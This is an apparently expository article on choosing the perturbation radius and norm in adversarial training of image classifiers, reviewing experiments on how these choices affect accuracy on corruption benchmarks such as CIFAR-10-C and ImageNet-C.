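# Choosing the perturbation size and norm in adversarial training for robustness to common image corruptions

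## Adversarial training, norms and corruption benchmarks

Adversarial training fits an image classifier to altered copies of its training images. For each image, the training program searches for the small change that most increases the model's loss, then trains the model on the altered image with the original label. Researchers developed the method to defend against attackers who make a classifier fail by changing an image too slightly for a person to notice.

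Many users have no attacker to worry about but need a classifier that still works on images taken with a cheap sensor in poor light, shot through fog, or extracted from heavily compressed video. They must decide whether to train adversarially and, if so, how large a change to the image to allow. This limit is called the radius, perturbation budget or epsilon (ε). Most published models use a radius that researchers chose with attackers in mind, and there is no obvious reason why it should also suit noise, blur and weather.

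### The objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method its standard form, a minimisation with a maximisation inside it:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\, w_{\theta}(x,y), \qquad\text{where}\quad w_{\theta}(x,y)=\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\, \ell\big(f_{\theta}(x+\delta),\,y\big)$$

Here x is an image, represented as a list of d values between 0 and 1, one for each colour channel of each pixel, and y is its correct label. D is the distribution of the pairs (x, y), and 𝔼 is the average over it. θ is the network's weights, and f_θ is the network with those weights. The loss ℓ, usually cross-entropy, increases as the network gives the correct label less probability. The perturbation δ is a list of d numbers to add to the image, and Δ is the set of allowed perturbations. w is the highest loss that any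 perturbation in Δ can cause on that image.

For the models relevant here, Δ is a ball containing every δ that has size at most ε and keeps the pixel values of x + δ between 0 and 1. Size is commonly measured with either the L2 or the L-infinity norm. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The L-infinity norm is the largest absolute change to any single pixel value.

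The survey *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) traces the min-max idea to work from 2015 and describes the 2017 recipe as the standard way to do adversarial training in practice. The recipe alternates between the two halves of the formula. It first attacks the current network to find a δ that raises the loss on each image in the batch, then updates θ with an ordinary gradient step on the perturbed images. Danskin's theorem justifies taking the gradient at the worst δ, but it assumes a smooth loss and an exact maximum, and neither assumption holds for real networks. Mądry and colleagues relied instead on observing that the adversarial loss fell steadily during training.

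### One step of the attack, or several

The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which despite its name climbs the loss here. It starts from zero or from a random point in the ball and repeats one update:

$$\delta^{(t+1)} = \Pi_{\Delta}\left[\delta^{(t)} + \alpha\, g^{(t)}\right]$$

The step size is α, and g is a direction computed from the gradient of the loss with respect to the perturbation. For the L-infinity norm, g is the sign of the gradient, so every pixel value moves up or down by α, however weakly it affects the loss. For the L2 norm, g is the gradient divided by its length, so the whole step has length α and the pixel values that most affect the loss move furthest.

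The projection Π brings δ back into the ball if a step has moved it outside. For L-infinity, it clips each entry of δ to the range from −ε to ε. For L2, it scales δ down to length ε if it is longer. The altered image is also clipped to the range of valid pixel values.

On CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven attack steps of 2/255 inside an L-infinity ball of radius 8/255. If a pixel value starts unchanged and its gradient keeps the same sign, it reaches the edge of the ball after four steps, and the projection keeps it there. Their wide network classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training. Under a 20-step attack, the adversarially trained network classified 45.8% correctly. The settings have changed little since. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of robustness to random perturbations,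 trains its PGD models on CIFAR-10 with ten steps of 2/255 at the same radius.

A single-step attack takes one step from zero with α equal to ε, which puts the perturbation on the boundary of the ball straight away:

$$\delta_{\infty} = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \ell), \qquad \delta_{2} = \varepsilon\,\frac{\nabla_x \ell}{\lVert\nabla_x \ell\rVert_2}$$

The L-infinity version is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and the L2 version is the fast gradient method (FGM). Training with either takes about twice the computation of ordinary training, because each batch requires one extra gradient, compared with ten for ten-step PGD.

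Training against a single-step attack risks catastrophic overfitting, in which the model learns to resist that attack but not a multi-step one. The risk grows with the training radius. In *SORA* (2026), a comparison of fast training methods on CIFAR-10, models trained with MultiGrad had 66.5% accuracy under a ten-step attack when the training radius was 4/255, and zero when it was 16/255. The models trained at 16/255 still classified about 75% of clean images correctly, so checking only clean accuracy would not have revealed the collapse.

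At small radii, the loss is nearly linear across the ball, so one gradient step finds nearly the same perturbation as many steps. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, therefore used single-step attacks in most of their experiments and switched to ten-step PGD for the L-infinity radii of 8/255 and 10/255. Single-step attacks are probably enough for anyone who needs only a small radius.

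### Why radii in different norms do not compare

An L2 radius of 0.5 looks much larger than an L-infinity radius of 8/255, which is about 0.03. In the sense that matters for most perturbations it is smaller. For any δ with d entries,

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_{\infty} \;\le\; \lVert\delta\rVert_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{d}\,\lVert\delta\rVert_{\infty}$$

The right-hand inequality becomes an equality when every entry has the same magnitude, as in an FGSM perturbation before any clipping at black or white. A perturbation with every entry at ±ε therefore has an L2 length of ε√d. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 pixel values, so √d is about 55.4. A 224 × 224 colour image, the usual input size for ImageNet photographs, has 150,528 values, so √d is about 388.

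| Image size | Training ball | Greatest L2 length | Change per value if spread evenly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32 × 32 | L-infinity, 1/255 | 0.22 | 1/255 |
| 32 × 32 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 1.74 | 8/255 |
| 32 × 32 | L2, 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.46/255 |
| 32 × 32 | L2, 0.5 | 0.50 | 2.3/255 |
| 224 × 224 | L-infinity, 4/255 | 6.1 | 4/255 |

Even this conversion is only a guide, because the balls have different shapes and neither contains the other. The L2 ball of radius 0.5 contains a perturbation that changes only one pixel value, by 0.5, or half the full range. The L-infinity ball of radius 8/255 excludes that perturbation but contains others with more than three times its L2 length. Image size also affects L2 length. The same change to every pixel value has an L2 length seven times greater at 224 by 224 than at 32 by 32, so an L2 radius copied from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet is in effect a much tighter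 limit.

The table includes the radii used by the main public leaderboard. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, fixed L-infinity 8/255 and L2 0.5 for CIFAR-10, and L-infinity 4/255 for ImageNet. They took these values from earlier literature, which had chosen them so that no perturbation inside the ball should change an image's true label. This criterion limits the size of an attack but has no bearing on how well a model handles corruptions such as fog. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) still describes 8/255 as the common choice on benchmarks such as CIFAR-10.

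The leaderboard ranks models by adversarial accuracy, the share of test images that a model classifies correctly under every perturbation in the ball. Nobody can compute this exactly for a large network. An attack gives an upper bound, since it may miss a perturbation that would cause a misclassification, and a weak attack makes the model look more robust than it is. Croce and colleagues use AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks, to keep the bound reasonably tight.

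### The corruption benchmarks

Corruption benchmarks have no attacker in them. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C by applying fifteen synthetic degradations to the ImageNet validation images, and supplied CIFAR-10-C alongside it. The corruptions fall into four groups:

- Noise: Gaussian noise, shot noise (from the discreteness of light) and impulse noise (a coloured salt-and-pepper effect).
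- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom.
- Weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness.
- Digital: contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Each corruption comes at five severities, which makes 75 test conditions. Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train on these corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to measure how a model performs on corruptions absent from its training. For tuning, they provided four extra validation corruptions, one per group: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation.

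ImageNet-100-C is a smaller version of ImageNet-C with images of 224 by 224 pixels. Kireev and colleagues kept every tenth ImageNet class because training a separate model for each candidate radius on all thousand classes would have taken too much computation.

Corruption accuracy is a plain average. If E(s,c) is the share of test images that the model gets wrong under corruption c at severity s, then

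$$\text{corruption accuracy} = 1 - \frac{1}{75}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}$$

Every condition has equal weight, so each group's share of the score depends on how many corruptions it contains. Noise makes up a fifth of the score, and each of the other groups makes up slightly more than a quarter. Images from a particular camera may have a very different mix of corruptions.

Many ImageNet papers instead report mean corruption error (mCE). They divide a model's total error on each of the fifteen corruptions by AlexNet's, then average the ratios. Lower is better, and AlexNet, a network from 2012, scores 100%. Kireev and colleagues report average accuracy on both datasets because CIFAR-10 has no standard AlexNet baseline.

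Small differences between papers can be misleading because not all papers average over the same corruptions. *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing* (2025) averages over nineteen, the fifteen plus the four validation ones, and so does a severity chart in *Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (2025). The extra four tend to be easier. One L2-trained CIFAR-10 model from Kireev and colleagues scored 83.4% on the fifteen and 86.9% on the four, which averages to 84.1% over all nineteen. A gain of 0.7 points between two papers can therefore come from the list of corruptions alone.

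ImageNet-C results also depend on the image files. The official images are lightly compressed JPEGs, so even the "Gaussian noise" images have some compression damage, and researchers who generate the corruptions in memory get somewhat different results. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) also notes that published work has used slightly different processing pipelines.

The corruptions are synthetic, so success on them may not carry over to real fog or camera shake. In May 2022 Croce and colleagues added a second ImageNet set, 3D Common Corruptions, to their leaderboard, partly because its corruptions are more realistic. Most of the direct evidence on training radius still comes from the 2019 benchmarks.

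### How far the corruptions lie from the training ball

Kireev and colleagues measured the average L2 distance between clean CIFAR-10 images and their corrupted versions:

| Group | Corruption | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noise | Gaussian | 2.19 | 3.26 | 4.31 | 4.83 | 5.34 |
| Noise | Shot | 1.67 | 2.35 | 3.68 | 4.22 | 5.13 |
| Noise | Impulse | 3.08 | 4.37 | 5.35 | 6.92 | 8.20 |
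| Blur | Defocus | 0.43 | 1.06 | 1.61 | 2.09 | 2.98 |
| Blur | Glass | 4.70 | 4.64 | 4.27 | 6.73 | 6.28 |
| Blur | Motion | 2.40 | 3.51 | 4.33 | 4.32 | 4.97 |
| Blur | Zoom | 3.04 | 3.56 | 4.20 | 4.83 | 5.40 |
| Weather | Snow | 2.92 | 5.83 | 6.60 | 9.10 | 12.17 |
| Weather | Frost | 6.86 | 10.14 | 11.39 | 10.45 | 10.26 |
| Weather | Fog | 2.81 | 5.54 | 7.18 | 8.45 | 10.20 |
| Weather | Brightness | 2.26 | 4.59 | 6.85 | 9.01 | 12.95 |
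| Digital | Contrast | 2.80 | 5.60 | 6.71 | 7.83 | 9.51 |
| Digital | Elastic | 7.37 | 6.79 | 6.11 | 5.67 | 4.76 |
| Digital | Pixelation | 1.25 | 1.77 | 1.97 | 2.48 | 3.04 |
| Digital | JPEG | 1.59 | 1.95 | 2.07 | 2.20 | 2.38 |

Independent noise of standard deviation σ on every pixel value has an L2 length close to σ√d, where √d is the conversion factor from the previous table. The values 2.19 and 5.34 in the Gaussian row therefore correspond to standard deviations of roughly 0.04 and 0.10.

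A corrupted image's distance from the clean image is a poor guide to how hard it is to classify. Images altered by elastic transformation get closer to the clean image as severity rises. In the same study, a network with standard training correctly classified 93.3% of the brightness images but only 47.1% of those with Gaussian noise, although the brightness images are further from the clean images on average. A uniform shift in brightness changes every pixel value but leaves the object as recognisable as before.

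Still, the distances are large compared with the usual training radii. Only one of the 75 conditions, the mildest defocus blur, has an average distance below the benchmark L2 radius of 0.5. An L-infinity radius of 8/255 allows an L2 length of at most 1.74, and the average distance exceeds that in 69 conditions. This might suggest that users who care about corruptions should train with a much larger radius than the attack literature uses and accept the loss of clean accuracy.

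In experiments, however, Kireev and colleagues got the best corruption accuracy on CIFAR-10-C with an L2 radius of about 0.1, a fifth of the benchmark value. The average L2 distance between corrupted and clean images over all 75 conditions is about 5, roughly fifty times that radius. Robustness to attacks does not extend far beyond the training radius, so it is odd that training with such a small radius helps with corruptions at all. Any explanation has to depend on the difference between worst-case perturbations and those not chosen by an adversary.

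## Tests of published robust models

The first evidence on how adversarial training affects robustness to corruptions came from researchers who compared other people's adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones on corruption benchmarks. The results conflicted. A well-known robust model scored almost five points higher than its ordinary counterpart on CIFAR-10-C, but two robust models scored about ten points lower than ordinary ones on ImageNet-C.

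### A gain on CIFAR-10-C

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, tested the CIFAR-10 network released by Mądry and colleagues, which was trained with an L-infinity radius of 8/255. They compared it with two wide residual networks, one with ordinary training and one with Gaussian augmentation, which adds random Gaussian noise to the training images. For each image, they drew the standard deviation of the noise at random between zero and an upper limit of 0.1. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the five severities.

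| Corruption | Ordinary | Adversarial | Difference | Gaussian augmentation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speckle noise | 62.8 | 81.8 | +19.0 | 91.1 |
| Shot noise | 59.3 | 82.8 | +23.5 | 91.8 |
| Impulse noise | 53.3 | 68.8 | +15.5 | 81.5 |
| Defocus blur | 85.5 | 83.5 | −2.0 | 80.0 |
| Glass blur | 51.1 | 80.2 | +29.1 | 79.6 |
| Motion blur | 81.2 | 80.5 | −0.7 | 71.6 |
| Zoom blur | 79.9 | 82.8 | +2.9 | 77.2 |
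| Gaussian blur | 75.3 | 82.1 | +6.8 | 74.2 |
| Snow | 83.3 | 82.6 | −0.7 | 87.3 |
| Fog | 90.4 | 72.7 | −17.7 | 71.5 |
| Brightness | 94.0 | 87.1 | −6.9 | 91.8 |
| Contrast | 92.2 | 77.0 | −15.2 | 58.9 |
| Elastic | 84.8 | 81.8 | −3.0 | 82.2 |
| Pixelation | 74.0 | 85.3 | +11.3 | 89.0 |
| JPEG | 77.2 | 85.4 | +8.2 | 90.0 |
| Average | 76.3 | 80.9 | +4.6 | 81.2 |

Despite the overall gain of 4.6 points, the robust model did better on only eight corruptions and worse on the other seven. On the eleven corruptions other than the three noises and glass blur, it was 1.5 points worse on average. The ordinary network would have been the better choice for hazy images.

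Ford and colleagues point out that adversarial training did better than Gaussian augmentation on blur. It was better on all five types of blur, by 0.6 points on glass blur and 8.9 on motion blur. Most of its advantage over the ordinary network on blur came from glass blur, and it was slightly worse than that network on defocus and motion blur.

The losses on fog and contrast grow with severity:

| Corruption and model | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
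| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contrast, ordinary | 94.7 | 94.2 | 93.7 | 92.5 | 85.7 |
| Contrast, adversarial | 86.7 | 84.6 | 82.1 | 76.4 | 55.3 |
| Fog, ordinary | 94.9 | 94.8 | 94.0 | 91.7 | 76.6 |
| Fog, adversarial | 86.8 | 84.7 | 79.2 | 68.4 | 44.2 |

At severity 1, the robust model trails by about eight points, the same as the gap in clean accuracy that Mądry and colleagues reported, so mild fog barely widens the gap. By severity 5, it trails by 30 points on contrast and 32 on fog. Reporting only an average over corruptions can hide a failure like this. For example, *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* tests adversarially trained models on corrupted medical images and averages the results over contrast changes, noise, blur and JPEG compression.

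Robustness to small perturbations does not guarantee robustness to noise either. Ford and colleagues also tested a robust model that Mądry and colleagues trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.3, it classified 78.2% of digits correctly, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary model. With pepper noise, the figures were 27.5% and 81.4%. The robust model appears to have learned to threshold its input, treating each pixel as either black or white, which cancels small changes to pixel values but not large ones.

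### Compressed files and ImageNet-C scores

Ford and colleagues could not repeat the comparison on ImageNet because nobody had yet released a suitably robust ImageNet model. Instead, they tested two versions of Inception v3, one trained normally and one trained with Gaussian noise augmentation up to a standard deviation of 0.4. They scored both networks twice, first on corruptions they applied in memory and then on the JPEG files Hendrycks and Dietterich had released.

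| Corruption | Ordinary, in memory | Noise-trained, in memory | Ordinary, JPEG files | Noise-trained, JPEG files |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian noise | 40.3 | 67.5 | 36.6 | 40.3 |
| Shot noise | 38.7 | 67.5 | 34.3 | 38.8 |
| Glass blur | 26.4 | 39.4 | 19.3 | 29.8 |
| Contrast, severity 1 | 68.2 | 66.5 | 62.5 | 63.9 |
| Fog, severity 1 | 67.3 | 65.1 | 61.3 | 62.9 |

Noise training raised accuracy under Gaussian noise by 27 points when the images were tested in memory, but by fewer than four points on the released files, which are JPEG-compressed. The largest drop was for Gaussian noise at severity 5, where the noise-trained network's accuracy fell from 57% in memory to 10% on the released files. It classified one noisy picture as a space shuttle with 99% confidence and the compressed version as a submarine, although a person can hardly see the difference. This is probably because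 the network had learned to handle noise that is independent from pixel to pixel, and JPEG compression makes the noise less independent.

The choice of files can change which network looks better. On mild fog and mild contrast loss, the noise-trained network does worse than the ordinary one when the images are corrupted in memory, but better when they are read from the JPEG files. Two ImageNet-C papers can therefore disagree about a training method without either having made a mistake. The CIFAR-10 comparison above does not have this problem, because CIFAR-10-C is distributed as uncompressed arrays.

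### Losses on ImageNet-C

By 2020 several groups had released robust ImageNet models. Rusak, Schott and colleagues, in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, tested three of them against ordinary networks, using the released JPEG files:

- a ResNet-50 from "adversarial training for free", a cheaper version of the usual recipe by Shafahi and co-workers
- a ResNet-152 from Xie and co-workers, who combined adversarial training with denoising inside the network
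- an AlexNet from universal adversarial training, in which one perturbation has to work on many images.

The noise column below does not appear in their paper, but it follows from their two averages, to within about half a point.

| Model | All corruptions | Without noise | Noise only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 39.2 | 42.3 | 27 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial | 29.1 | 32.0 | 18 |
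| ResNet-152, ordinary | 45.0 | 47.9 | 33 |
| ResNet-152, adversarial | 35.0 | 35.9 | 31 |
| AlexNet, ordinary | 21.1 | 23.9 | 10 |
| AlexNet, universal adversarial | 22.2 | 23.1 | 19 |

The two ResNets lost about ten points each, with especially large losses on fog and contrast. AlexNet gained a point overall, entirely from noise. Compression may have hidden some of the benefit on noise, as it did for Ford and colleagues' noise-trained network. But noise makes up only a fifth of the score, and both ResNets lost at least ten points on the other corruptions.

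Much of the robust ResNet-50's loss of accuracy on corrupted images was already present on clean ones. It classified 60.5% of clean ImageNet images correctly, against 76.1% for the ordinary network. Its corruption accuracy was 48% of its clean accuracy, compared with 52% for the ordinary network. On CIFAR-10, going by the clean accuracies that Mądry and colleagues reported, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by eight points, about half as much as on ImageNet, and raised the same ratio from 80% to 93%. Adversarial training therefore made the CIFAR-10 model much less sensitive to corruption, but not the ImageNet model.

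Other early results were mixed. Rusak and colleagues report that Hendrycks and Dietterich found better corruption robustness on a reduced version of ImageNet after adversarial logit pairing, a variant of adversarial training that also pulls a network's outputs for clean and attacked images together. Later work found that this method did not improve adversarial robustness, so its gain on corruptions is little evidence about robust models. *Stylized Adversarial Defense* (2020) tested a model trained with TRADES, another variant of adversarial training, on 50,000 images per corruption, the same number as in CIFAR-10-C. The TRADES model was clearly less accurate than an ordinary one, the opposite of Ford and colleagues' result.

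Kireev and colleagues describe a belief, common at the time, that adversarial training reduces accuracy on corrupted images or at least does not improve it. They cite, among others, the 2021 paper in which Hendrycks and colleagues introduced the augmentation method DeepAugment. They also point out that the earlier tests used public models without adjusting the perturbation radius.

### Surveys of many public models

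Testing more models might show whether the norm or the radius matters. Croce and colleagues tested the CIFAR-10 models in their public collection on CIFAR-10-C. Of these, 39 were trained for L-infinity robustness and 17 for L2. Robust models tended to do considerably better than ordinary ones, and the L2 models did especially well.

The comparison cannot establish that L2 is the better norm for corruptions. At the leaderboards' radii, the L2 ball is the tighter limit for most perturbations, so training with it probably reduces clean accuracy less. The best L2 model on the leaderboard classified 95.7% of clean images correctly, slightly more than an ordinary network's 94.8%, while every highly robust L-infinity model was noticeably less accurate on clean images than an ordinary network. Some groups also trained on extra data, which improves both clean and adversarial accuracy.

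In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested 706 robust models. They considered the earlier survey too narrow to support general conclusions because its trend rested on 39 models from two architecture families and three kinds of shift. Their score for accuracy on shifted images weights the fifteen corruptions and four image sets from other sources equally, as two halves, so it is not a CIFAR-10-C score. It still helps show what makes one robust model better than another outside its training conditions.

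Their main table of L-infinity models for CIFAR-10 has twenty entries, with clean accuracies from 83.3% to 95.2% and adversarial accuracies from 43.3% to 70.7%. Every model, however, is between 16 and 19 points less accurate on shifted images than on clean ones. Two of the models have adversarial accuracies of 66.2% and 56.7% but nearly equal clean accuracies, 88.7% and 87.5%. On shifted images they score 70.6% and 70.2%. Anyone choosing a public robust model for degraded images should probably look at its clean accuracy before its leaderboard rank.

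Li and colleagues mostly measured adversarial accuracy on shifted images, where an attacker perturbs an image that is already corrupted. For the CIFAR-10 L-infinity models, this accuracy fell by 18 points on average, but by 30 under fog and 32 under contrast loss, the two corruptions on which Ford and colleagues' robust model did worst. Noise usually did less damage. Gaussian noise lowered accuracy by 9 points on average, though one otherwise strong model lost 46.

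*Robust NAS under adversarial training* (2024) covers 6,466 adversarially trained architectures. Across them, adversarial accuracy correlates fairly strongly with accuracy on the most severe version of every CIFAR-10-C corruption except contrast. This does not show that a larger radius would improve both kinds of accuracy in the same network, because the comparison is between architectures, and a better architecture can improve both at once. On ImageNet, *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) compared 55 models and found that, within the same architecture, more adversarial robustness went with less robustness to natural changes in the images.

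*Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) comes closest to a survey by radius. It tests ordinary networks and twenty robust ImageNet models: a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50, each trained at five L2 radii and five L-infinity radii. The ratio of ImageNet-C accuracy to clean accuracy was roughly the same for all of them. This suggests that a robust ImageNet model does worse on corruptions mainly because it is less accurate overall, which is consistent with most of the loss in Rusak and colleagues' ResNet-50. Small gains are still possible, because the ratios were only roughly equal. For a network with 76% clean accuracy, a change of 0.01 in the ratio changes ImageNet-C accuracy by about three quarters of a point, and a modest benefit at one small radius could easily go unnoticed in a plot of twenty models.

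In the large collections of public models, radius, architecture, training data and augmentation all vary together, so a difference between two models could have several causes. The CIFAR-10 leaderboards also concentrate on one radius per norm, so there is little variation in radius to study. The groups that trained these models chose that radius to defend against attacks rather than corruptions.

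### The same radius with opposite results

Even two tests at the same radius on the same dataset can give different results. In their later sweep over radii, Kireev and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 at L-infinity 8/255 and got 73.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, slightly below the 74.5% of their ordinary network. Ford and colleagues had found a gain of 4.6 points at that radius. The ordinary networks in the two studies differ by only about two points, while the robust ones differ by seven, so most of the discrepancy comes from the robust models.

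The two studies scored slightly different sets of corruptions. Ford and colleagues' fifteen include two of the validation corruptions, speckle noise and Gaussian blur, in place of Gaussian noise and frost. This exaggerates the gain somewhat, but it cannot explain why the two studies' results have opposite signs. On the thirteen shared corruptions, Ford and colleagues' robust model was 3.4 points ahead on average. To cancel that gain on the standard fifteen, the model would have had to lose 44 points in total on Gaussian noise and frost, and it had gained at least 15 points on each of the other noises.

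That leaves the networks and how the two groups trained them. Kireev and colleagues themselves give both as reasons for the different numbers:

| | Ford and colleagues | Kireev and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robust network | Released wide residual network | PreAct ResNet-18, which they trained themselves |
| Training attack | 7 steps | 10 steps |
| Ordinary network, corruption accuracy | 76.3% | 74.5% |
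| Robust network, corruption accuracy | 80.9% | 73.8% |

Kireev and colleagues also trained for 150 epochs and scored the final network, with no early stopping.

Network size is a plausible cause. A small network may lose more clean accuracy than a large one when trained with the same perturbation radius, and Li and colleagues' table suggests that its accuracy on shifted images would fall too. The only PreAct ResNet-18 among their twenty models has the lowest clean accuracy, 83.3%, although its fast training recipe may also have contributed. If size is the cause, a radius that helps a wide network with corruptions could be too large for a ResNet-18.

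## Controlled sweeps over radius and norm

To separate the effect of the radius from that of the network, researchers have to train one architecture many times, changing only the radius. Kireev and colleagues did this in a 2022 UAI paper. On CIFAR-10, a small radius raised corruption accuracy by almost nine points, and a radius ten times larger left it below that of ordinary training. On ImageNet-100, the best radius raised it by less than one point.

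### Networks and grids

Kireev and colleagues trained a PreAct ResNet-18, an 18-layer residual network, from random weights on each dataset, for 150 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 100 epochs on ImageNet-100. They perturbed every training image. They used only random flips and crops as augmentation, because stronger augmentations can resemble the test corruptions and would confound the comparison.

| Dataset | Norm | Radii tried | Best radius |
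| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | L2 | eight values from 0.01 to 1, listed in the next table | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity | 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, all over 255 | 1/255 |
| ImageNet-100 | L2 | 0.02, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.05 |
| ImageNet-100 | L-infinity | 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2, 3 and 4, all over 255 | 0.05/255 |

When the best radius fell at the edge of a grid, they extended the grid. They chose the best radius by accuracy on the test corruptions, which could inflate the reported accuracy. Choosing on the validation corruptions instead changed only the L-infinity radius for ImageNet-100 and left the test accuracy the same.

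### A rise and fall on CIFAR-10

The L2 sweep shows the effect of the radius most clearly. The scores are percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, averaged over all corruptions and severities.

| L2 radius | Corruption accuracy | Change from ordinary training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (ordinary training) | 74.6 | |
| 0.01 | 78.2 | +3.6 |
| 0.05 | 81.9 | +7.3 |
| 0.08 | 83.1 | +8.5 |
| 0.1 | 83.4 | +8.8 |
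| 0.15 | 83.3 | +8.7 |
| 0.2 | 82.9 | +8.3 |
| 0.5 | 79.4 | +4.8 |
| 1 | 73.7 | −0.9 |

Even a radius of 0.01 gives two fifths of the largest gain. The curve is nearly flat between 0.08 and 0.2, so searching for the exact optimum adds little. Doubling the best radius reduces the gain by half a point, and halving it reduces the gain by a point and a half. The usual attack radius of 0.5 gives only about half of the largest gain.

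The L-infinity results follow the same pattern. Corruption accuracy was 82.7% at a radius of 1/255, eight points above ordinary training, but 73.8% at the benchmark radius of 8/255, slightly below ordinary training. Anyone who tested this network only at the benchmark radius would have concluded that adversarial training does not help with corruptions.

Kireev and colleagues repeated the search with a larger network, the wide residual network WRN-28-10. Its corruption accuracy rose from 75.6% to 84.8% with L-infinity training and to 85.5% with L2 training. Both gains are about one percentage point larger than on the ResNet-18.

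Kireev and colleagues give only the best score for each norm on the wide network, so it is unclear whether a larger network tolerates a larger radius. However, Ford and colleagues' robust network, which Kireev and colleagues say had the same architecture, was trained with an L-infinity radius of 8/255 and scored 80.9%, about four points below the tuned 84.8%. Even allowing for the other differences between the two studies, 8/255 is probably too large for corruptions on a wide network as well.

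### How much of the L2 advantage comes from the norm

L2 training did better than L-infinity training in nearly every comparison, but the size of its lead depends on the radii compared. The table gives corruption accuracy in per cent.

| Comparison | L2 | L-infinity | L2 lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, usual attack radii (0.5 and 8/255) | 79.4 | 73.8 | 5.6 |
| CIFAR-10, best radii, ResNet-18 | 83.4 | 82.7 | 0.7 |
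| CIFAR-10, best radii, WRN-28-10 | 85.5 | 84.8 | 0.7 |
| ImageNet-100, best radii, ResNet-18 | 48.4 | 47.7 | 0.7 |
| CIFAR-10, similar L2 length (0.2 and 1/255) | 82.9 | 82.7 | 0.2 |

At the usual attack radii, L2 training leads L-infinity training by 5.6 points, but the L-infinity ball allows perturbations about 3.5 times as long. L2 training also does badly at large sizes, and at a radius of 1 it is already worse than ordinary training. Most of the 5.6-point gap therefore comes from perturbation size, which probably also explains part of the lead that L2 models had in Croce and colleagues' survey.

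Matching the L2 lengths does not make the comparison entirely fair either, because perturbations of the same length can differ in strength. For a small perturbation the loss is nearly linear. If g is the gradient of the loss at the image, the largest increases that the two balls allow are

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\varepsilon_2} g\cdot\delta = \varepsilon_2\lVert g\rVert_2, \qquad \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon_\infty} g\cdot\delta = \varepsilon_\infty\lVert g\rVert_1$$

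where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of g. To give both perturbations the same length, set ε₂ equal to ε∞√d. The L-infinity increase divided by the L2 increase is then

$$\frac{\lVert g\rVert_1}{\sqrt{d}\,\lVert g\rVert_2} \le 1$$

The ratio is about 0.8 if the entries of g follow a normal distribution with mean zero, and about 0.3 if a tenth of the entries have equal magnitude and the rest are zero. An L-infinity attack moves every pixel value by the same amount, so much of its L2 length comes from changes that barely affect the loss. L-infinity training should therefore work best at a somewhat greater L2 length than L2 training. This is consistent with the sweep, where the best L-infinity radius was 1/255, which corresponds to an L2 length of up to 0.22, and the best L2 radius was 0.1.

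The grids also favour L2 slightly. Kireev and colleagues tried five L2 radii from 0.05 to 0.2, but only two of their L-infinity radii, 0.5/255 and 1/255, correspond to L2 lengths in roughly that range. A finer L-infinity grid might narrow the remaining gap.

Adding AugMix, an augmentation method that mixes several altered copies of an image, shrank L2's lead further. L2 was ahead by 0.5 points with AugMix alone, and the norms tied at 89.0% when training also included AugMix's consistency loss, which penalises different outputs for different copies. Someone who already trains at a small L-infinity radius has little reason to switch to L2. In the L2 sweep, a badly chosen radius lowered accuracy by almost ten points, far more than the choice of norm did.

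### A learned distance in place of a norm

L2 length is a poor measure of how much a corruption alters an image for a classifier, so a better distance might make a better training ball. Kireev and colleagues tried LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), which compares the activations that two images produce inside a neural network:

$$d_{\mathrm{LPIPS}}(x,x')^2=\sum_{l}\alpha_l\,\lVert\phi_l(x)-\phi_l(x')\rVert_2^2$$

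Here φ_l(x) is the list of activations in layer l and α_l is that layer's weight. For most corruptions, LPIPS distance follows the error rate more closely than L2 distance does as severity increases. The exception is noise, where LPIPS rises very quickly.

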